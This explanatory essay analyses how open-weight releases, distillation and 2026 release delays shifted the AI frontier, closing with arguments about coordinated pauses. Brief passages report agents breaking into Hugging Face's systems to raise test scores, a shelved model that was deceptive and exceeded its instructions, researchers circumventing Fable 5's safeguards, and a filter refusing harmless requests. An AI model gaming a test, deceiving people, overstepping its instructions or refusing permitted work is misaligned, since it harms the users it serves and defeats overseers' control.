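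People built on LLaMA within days. On 13 March, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a small LLaMA model that they had trained, for less than $600, to follow instructions. By the end of the month, a group of mostly Berkeley researchers had made Vicuna, a better chatbot, and volunteers had written software that ran LLaMA on a laptop. Because the weights were available, none of them had to pay to train a model from scratch. But Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and Vicuna on conversations that users had had with ChatGPT. Both needed this training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, as well as LLaMA, so they cannot show what the weights contributed alone.

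If LLaMA had never appeared, outsiders would probably have had a comparable model to build on about three months later. GPT-NeoX-20B and OPT-175B were already available, though they were weaker for their size. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B on 25 May, and the American company MosaicML released MPT-30B on 22 June. Falcon-40B scores 103.5 on the ECI and MPT-30B scores 99.9, compared with 105.3 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The institute says it began training Falcon-40B in December 2022, before Meta announced LLaMA, which is good evidence that it worked independently. However, it might not have published the weights without Meta's example.

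Removing Meta's whole program would have mattered more than withholding the weights. In September 2023 the French company Mistral released a model that scored 111.4, nearly as high as the largest Llama 2, which had ten times as many parameters. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on LLaMA. In November the Chinese company 01.AI reached 117.4 with Yi-34B, which used LLaMA's architecture but weights that 01.AI had trained itself. Mistral and 01.AI gained from Meta's staff and published design, and would have gained about as much if Meta had kept the weights private.

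LLaMA had little direct effect on the frontier. The largest Llama 2 scored 113.1, almost 13 points below GPT-4's score from four months earlier, so OpenAI had no reason to copy it.

The evidence that open-weight releases affected outside research is mostly counts of citations and studies. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that governments should make leading labs release small open models, reports that the LLaMA paper collected about 15,800 citations, the most of any AI paper from 2023. More than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies used models derived from LLaMA, and several of their methods were later used in closed frontier models. The paper calls this a natural experiment, but it has no comparison group. Many of the same researchers would have used Falcon or MPT if LLaMA had not been released.

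Scientists would have missed open weights in general much more than LLaMA. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) finds that 78% of the large pretrained models that scientists adopted were open, and that scientists customized open models in 40% of cases and closed models in 18%. Most of this use involved models that process images, so these figures provide little evidence about LLaMA.

### DeepSeek R1

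R1 was much closer to the frontier than LLaMA had been. DeepSeek published it on 20 January 2025, four months after o1-preview, with a paper on the method and a license that let others train models on R1's answers.

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of words) for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) points out that the open weights also limited what anyone could charge for R1, because any company could rent chips and offer the same model.

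Rivals did not immediately match R1's price. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts the price of reasoning models at $15 per million input tokens in late 2024, $0.55 in the quarter of R1's release and $10 the next quarter. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025, but by then it was also competing with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For language models in general, Du finds the sharpest break in prices in May 2024, eight months before R1. That month, DeepSeek released its open V2 model at $0.14, and OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, a sixth of GPT-4's price. The reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the statistical evidence for the break, because it assumes a date fixed in advance, whereas Du searched for the date with the strongest result. The effects of two launches in the same month are also hard to separate.

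Closed labs could keep their prices up because customers did not switch easily. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* finds that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of equal ability, and *State of AI* (2026) finds that price has only a weak influence on which models people use. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four main American labs received 64% of the traffic on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, in the week of R1's release and 62% a year later. Their share fell to 23% by July 2026, but their traffic had grown almost fortyfold since R1. OpenRouter handles a small and unrepresentative part of the market, so these shares are only a rough guide.

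The cut in chip spending that investors expected after R1 did not happen. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, although Taboga cautions that companies were also reporting earnings at the time. Microsoft kept to its plan, announced on 3 January, to spend $80 billion on AI data centers that fiscal year. In April, Meta raised its planned investment for 2025 from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the following year. Nobody knows what the companies would have spent without R1.

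R1's clearest effect was on other labs' release decisions. A week after it came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "we will pull up some releases". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, opened its ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. However, an earlier release does not mean that the lab finished the model sooner. The same caveat applies to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, a few days after Moonshot's Kimi K3. Some commentators suspected that American labs hold trained models in reserve to release when a competitor does, but Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this.

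### Weights, method or publicity?

Comparing two other Chinese reasoning models helps separate the causes, because their developers published different things. The scores are the developers' own results on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest.

| Model | Date | Weights published | Method published | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | Yes | No | 50.0% |
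| Moonshot, Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | No | Yes | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 20 January 2025 | Yes | Yes | 79.8% |

QwQ was released as an open-weight reasoning model almost eight weeks before R1, and Kimi k1.5, which had a published method, was nearly as good as R1 at mathematics, but neither drew nearly as much attention. Apparently neither open weights nor a published method was enough alone. With only three models, we can't tell whether R1 drew more attention because it combined the two or because DeepSeek also offered a low price and a free app.

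Publicity contributed a lot to the stock market's reaction. DeepSeek had published its low training cost on 26 December and released R1's weights on 20 January, but Nvidia's shares did not plunge until 27 January, when DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's American download chart. Shares in Zhipu, a rival lab, fell 35% within two days of Moonshot announcing Kimi K3, when Moonshot had promised the weights but not yet released them.

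Researchers repeated R1's results using its published method and, in some cases, published weights as well. In January a team at Berkeley applied the method to a small Alibaba model for about $30 and got it to check its own work on number puzzles. The team needed the paper but not R1's weights. DeepSeek had also released smaller models trained on R1's answers. Another Berkeley group spent about $4,500 on further reinforcement learning for the smallest of these, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and raised its score on the AIME problems from 28.9% to 43%. Without the published weights, that group would have had to create a similar starting model first.

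For the larger labs that followed DeepSeek, the design seems to have mattered more than the weights. Moonshot based Kimi K2, released in July 2025, closely on the architecture of DeepSeek's V3 but trained its own weights. Kimi K2.6, the best open model of May 2026, is a descendant of K2.

There is much less evidence that R1 improved the best models. OpenAI already had a working method. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet five weeks after R1, which is hardly enough time to learn a new method and train a model with it. Later models may have borrowed from DeepSeek, but closed labs rarely disclose this. A fair guess is that R1 moved the frontier by weeks rather than months, mostly by changing release dates.

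### What the newer studies measure

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) compiles the history of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% to 39%, and that many of these developers adapt or compress other people's models.

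Some of these adaptations are improvements. Jin and colleagues find that in every size class, the best models derived from an open release match or beat the original on standard benchmarks, with the largest gains among small models. Part of this gain comes from picking the best of many models. If 1,000 derived models were no better than the original and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of them would still score about three points higher than the original on average.

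Economists have looked for causal effects on financial outcomes rather than on capability. Björkegren compared American bond yields around 23 open and 24 closed releases. Long-term yields typically rose by about 0.1 percentage points in the 15 trading days on either side of open releases and fell by about as much around closed ones. Reading these changes as effects of the releases requires assuming that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves yields. The windows also overlap, with an average trading day falling into about two of them. Björkegren adjusts for this by assuming that the effects of overlapping releases add together. Even if the result is right, it concerns what investors believe about the economy, and they may be wrong about AI.

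Impink and Wright matched similar software start-ups and compared their funding. Those that used generative AI in openly developed products raised about 15% less than their matches. Start-ups aiming at broad markets raised about 30% more if they adopted the technology within six months of its release. Matching accounts only for differences researchers can observe, and founders who choose open development may differ in other ways.

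*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates a model of companies' decisions to open their weights. The immediate benefits of doing so were less than half the costs, so companies seem to be investing in later adoption. If so, other labs could decide to open their weights after seeing one lab succeed with an open model, as Baidu's change of policy suggests.

None of these studies estimates how much sooner followers caught up or how much further the frontier moved. Meta's license for its Llama 3.2 image models excluded developers based in the European Union, which offers a possible natural experiment. A researcher could compare EU developers' work with that of developers in Britain and Switzerland. The difference might be small, since Alibaba had already released similar models that EU developers could use.

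### Can copying make up for less compute?

Epoch AI doubts that labs with few chips can stay level with the leaders by copying them, even if publication spreads knowledge easily. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. To make up for such a gap, poorer labs need methods that help them much more than they help richer ones.

Epoch argues that new inventions are unlikely to reduce followers' lag behind the leading labs. Rich labs can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and some inventions, such as the transformer, bring larger gains at larger scale. Even a lab that understood a new method immediately might need three months for a training run to copy it. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish, so an open release could help every lab progress without changing the lag.

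Distillation favors followers more clearly. Epoch guesses that it saves them several times the compute across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times. This roughly fits the measured lag. If effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, a tenfold shortage should put a lab almost eleven months behind. Open models are about six months behind by the strict test, which corresponds to a shortage of

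13^0.5 = 3.6 times.

On this rough calculation, copying and the followers' own ideas make up for a factor of nearly three.

R1 is the best counterexample. Epoch guesses that o1 took ten times as much training compute as R1, yet R1 roughly matched it on several benchmarks within months. Epoch accepts that another breakthrough like reasoning could let a poorer lab catch up again. Distillation can also reduce the compute needed by far more than tenfold in a narrow field such as school mathematics, which may be all that some customers need. The shortage could also shrink if Chinese labs rent, smuggle or manufacture more chips.

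But distillation may become less useful as AI takes on longer tasks. A model that has only imitated a better one has not learned to recover from its own mistakes. Taboga gives a simple formula. If the imitator departs from its teacher's path with probability ε at each step, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

If the error rate per step (ε) is 1%, the chance of at least one error is about 10% in a 10-step task and 87% in a 200-step task. The follower could use reinforcement learning to teach its model to recover from errors, but it lacks the compute to do so.

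Keeping weights closed does not prevent distillation, because a follower can buy a model's answers and train on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude, a closed model, and learn from them. An open model still helps followers more, because no company can block their access to it. They can also read its full reasoning, which closed labs usually hide or summarize.

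## Releases delayed by governments and by labs

While an open-weight release gives more people access to a model, governments and labs can also hold a finished model back, as they did several times in 2026.

The effect on the trend depends on what stops. A late release need not delay the next model, because the lab can still use the finished one, but if training stops, every later model may be late too. Suppose the leading lab loses d months and its nearest rival is ℓ months behind. If the rival carries on as before, the world frontier is late by

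min(d, ℓ) months,

because the rival reaches the same level after ℓ months whatever the leader does. A delay at a lab that is not in front leaves the frontier where it was, though that lab's customers still have to wait.

### The delays of 2026

The last column of the table goes by scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Delay | Did training stop? | Best model on sale meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
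| Claude Fable 5 | Off the market for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July | No sign of it | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited to selected partners for 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July | No sign of it | GPT-5.5 Pro, then Fable 5 from 1 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Length unknown, released in early September | Partly, for two weeks | Fable 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, never released | No sign of it | GPT-6 Astra, then Fable 5.2 |

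Three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it or Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered to selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases.

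The order restricted the use of two finished models, and nothing suggests that Anthropic stopped training new ones. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions that the order also covered the company's foreign employees, so it did affect work inside the lab. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If the whole company had lost that help for 19 days, it would have fallen about nine and a half days behind, which is a rough upper limit on the delay. The actual delay was probably much smaller, because American staff could keep using the models and everyone still had Claude Opus 4.8.

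Customers could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored almost as high as Fable 5, or fall back on Opus 4.8. So for 19 days a rival had the best model on the market. Some of the loss continued after the order ended, because the new filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users also complained of refusals on basic biology questions.

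On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first leading American model to be cleared through a federal review and reports that OpenAI made many changes during the talks.

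The 13-day delay probably did not affect the frontier as Epoch measures it, because Fable 5 still had the highest score on 1 September. It may have mattered more to users. Altman said the largest version of GPT-5.6 matched or beat its rivals at programming, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a cheaper version that performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. If the government reviewed every new model for 13 days, every release would come 13 days later, but the slope of the trend would not change. If each review took longer than the last, the trend would become less steep.

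OpenAI's slowdown that summer went further, because it interrupted training. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to improve their scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. The largest planned run was delayed for longer, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives its restart date as 28 August. Altman was discussing the pause by 30 July, so if that run was among those stopped by then, it lost at least four weeks.

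The new safety measures also have a continuing cost. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computation as running it. If that applied to all of OpenAI's compute, the company would reach each level of effective compute later by

log 1.2 / log 13 = 0.07 years,

or 26 days. This is an upper limit, since the initial training on text needs no such monitoring, but it shows that a routine precaution can cost as much time as a pause that makes headlines.

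GPT-6 Astra came out in early September with a score of about 169, when Epoch's trendline was near 165.5. It was about three months ahead of the trend even though its training had stopped for two weeks, and it might have been further ahead without the pause. No other lab passed it until November, so any delay to its release delayed the world frontier by the same amount, probably a few weeks. Of the four cases, this one is the most likely to have moved the frontier.

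On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was too often deceptive and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes the decision as a delay, which fits the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI is very unlikely to have stopped development if it had a replacement ready within seven weeks.

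By then Anthropic had taken the lead with Fable 5.2. GPT-6.1 Astra might have held the record for a few weeks in October, but OpenAI has not published enough about it to tell. Customers went without a somewhat more capable model for about a month, but its developer considered the model deceptive, so it isn't clear that they lost anything.

### Nineteen days on the index

The June order is not visible in Epoch's chart. Epoch dates Fable 5 from its release on 9 June, so the frontier does not drop during the 19 days when nobody could buy the model.

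Suppose instead that the order had made Fable 5 and every later model 19 days late. At 15 points a year the frontier would have been lower by

15 × 19/365 = 0.78 points.

Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 is more than eight times that wide. A single new record is no more informative, because the bottom of Epoch's range for a new record on 3 December was 3.6 points below the trendline. A model would have to be about 88 days late to look unusual.

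Averaging over many models helps, but slowly. If s is the typical scatter of one record around the line and δ is the drop, an analyst who wants the drop to be twice its standard error needs about

n = 8s²/δ²

records before the event and as many after it. The bottom of Epoch's range implies an s of about 2.2 points, which gives 64 records on each side. Labs set 13 in the 21 months to June 2026, so collecting 64 more would take over eight years, and the trend would have to stay straight the whole time.

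A six-month delay of the whole frontier, by contrast, would lower the line by 7.5 points, and we would need only a few models to detect it. Calendar dates are a better guide to the delays of 2026 than the index is. We know to the day how long Fable 5 was off the market, but we don't know when its successors would otherwise have appeared.

### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked all labs in an open letter to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to Gizmodo.

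No leading lab announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but gave no sign that the letter was the reason. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, which had released a chatbot by November.

No model beat GPT-4 on the capabilities index for 352 days, almost twice as long as the pause the letter asked for. Rivals were training throughout that time, and the record stood because GPT-4 had been so far ahead, not because labs had paused. A flat or steep stretch in the frontier is therefore poor evidence of whether labs were holding back.

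GPT-4's release was delayed longer than that of any of the 2026 models. OpenAI finished its initial training in August 2022 and then spent about seven months testing and adjusting it. Few people outside the company knew, so the delay caused no argument. It also did little to calm the race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and that set off a rush of investment even though it ran on an older, weaker model.

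### Technologies that societies did slow

Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputed, in a December 2022 essay, the idea that nobody can restrain a technology that promises large rewards. That idea may explain why the letter failed. Her examples of restraint include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. She also mentions vaccines against group A streptococcus. The bacterium kills about half a million people a year, but American regulators kept the vaccines out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s.

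Many of these technologies slowed without a treaty. Hardly any country has pursued human cloning, for instance, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes, although no international agreement required it to. Grace argues that ordinary regulation, professional ethics and public distaste can hold back valuable work for decades, often without anyone intending to.

The closest parallel to the 2023 letter came in July 1974, when a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined the DNA of different organisms. Scientists largely complied for about seven months, until they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The US government then issued guidelines for the research it funded. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria, so the pause evidently did not cripple genetic engineering,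 though nobody knows how much sooner insulin would have come without it.

Asilomar had advantages that a pause in AI would lack. The biologists who called for the pause were leaders in the field, few people could do the experiments, and most of them depended on public grants. AI labs depend on customers and investors, and a lab that stops may lose both. Barnett and colleagues would add that AI, unlike cloning, offers a quick advantage to a country that allows it. But a frontier training run is easier to find than an experiment in a test tube, because it needs a very large data center with chips from a few suppliers.

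Grace's list has the same weakness as the lists of simultaneous discoveries. It shows that societies sometimes slow a technology, but not how often they try and fail. Most of its cases are also delays of decades, while an AI policy might aim for six months. The cases are much more useful for answering the claim that slowing AI is impossible than for estimating how long a given policy would delay it.

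### If one lab stops, and if they all do

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the usual argument against stopping AI development. If one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if all companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He thought democracies could slow down, but only modestly, if they first denied China the chips it needed to catch up.

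Calls for a slowdown grew during the year, and some came from the labs themselves. In June Anthropic called for a global pause in a post, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In July some OpenAI researchers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one of them, Leo Gao, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction." The dilemma in the article's title is that all the labs would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do.

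The reply to Amodei's objection is that labs delaying together affect the frontier differently from one lab delaying alone. The table gives the delay to the frontier, in months, for the earlier example of three labs that would reach a capability at months 0, 3 and 9.

| Labs that pause | Pause of 6 months | Pause of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 6 | 9 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 12 |

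If lab A pauses alone, the world benefits little, and a longer pause adds nothing. But a six-month agreement has to include only the labs within six months of the leader. It can leave out lab C, which is too far behind to overtake anyone in that time.

Since GPT-4, the leading model has typically stayed in front for about seven weeks, so a leader that paused alone for six months might delay the frontier by only about seven weeks. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months after American ones. If all American labs paused for six months and Chinese labs continued at their usual pace, the pause would delay the frontier by the full six months. A one-year pause would delay it by about seven months, or somewhat more, since Chinese labs would have fewer new American models to learn from. The Chinese lag therefore limits how long American labs can wait, and chip controls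 may lengthen that lag, which supports part of Amodei's argument.

A pause can cost less progress than its length suggests. A ban on large training runs would not stop chipmakers from delivering chips. If labs kept adding compute at the usual rate while their methods stood still for six months, they would afterward be behind by

6 × log 2.8 / log 13 = 2.4 months.

If research on methods also continued, labs might make up nearly all of the delay with their first large training run. An agreement meant to delay capabilities by six months would therefore have to limit more than training runs, or last longer than six months.

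The summer of 2026 was a small test of the objection, because OpenAI slowed down alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold, Anthropic maintained that its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Three months later Anthropic was ahead, as the objection predicts. But OpenAI had led the index for about two months in between, and METR found that Anthropic had been speeding up for reasons of its own. OpenAI's pause probably explains a few weeks of the gap between them, which reached about four months.

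OpenAI has since argued for common rules. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that labs could not keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" and asked for mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Mink notes in the newsletter The Rundown AI that the essay gives no numerical trigger for a pause and doesn't specify how long one would last. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before going further.

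OpenAI had just lost the lead, so it stood to gain from rules that would also bind its rivals. That is a reason to read the details of its proposal closely, but not to dismiss the idea. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has left open where the first threshold would be and how a lab would pass the check. These are the most important details because they determine how long the frontier would be delayed, which could be a week at most if every lab could pass within a week, or indefinitely if nobody knew how to pass.
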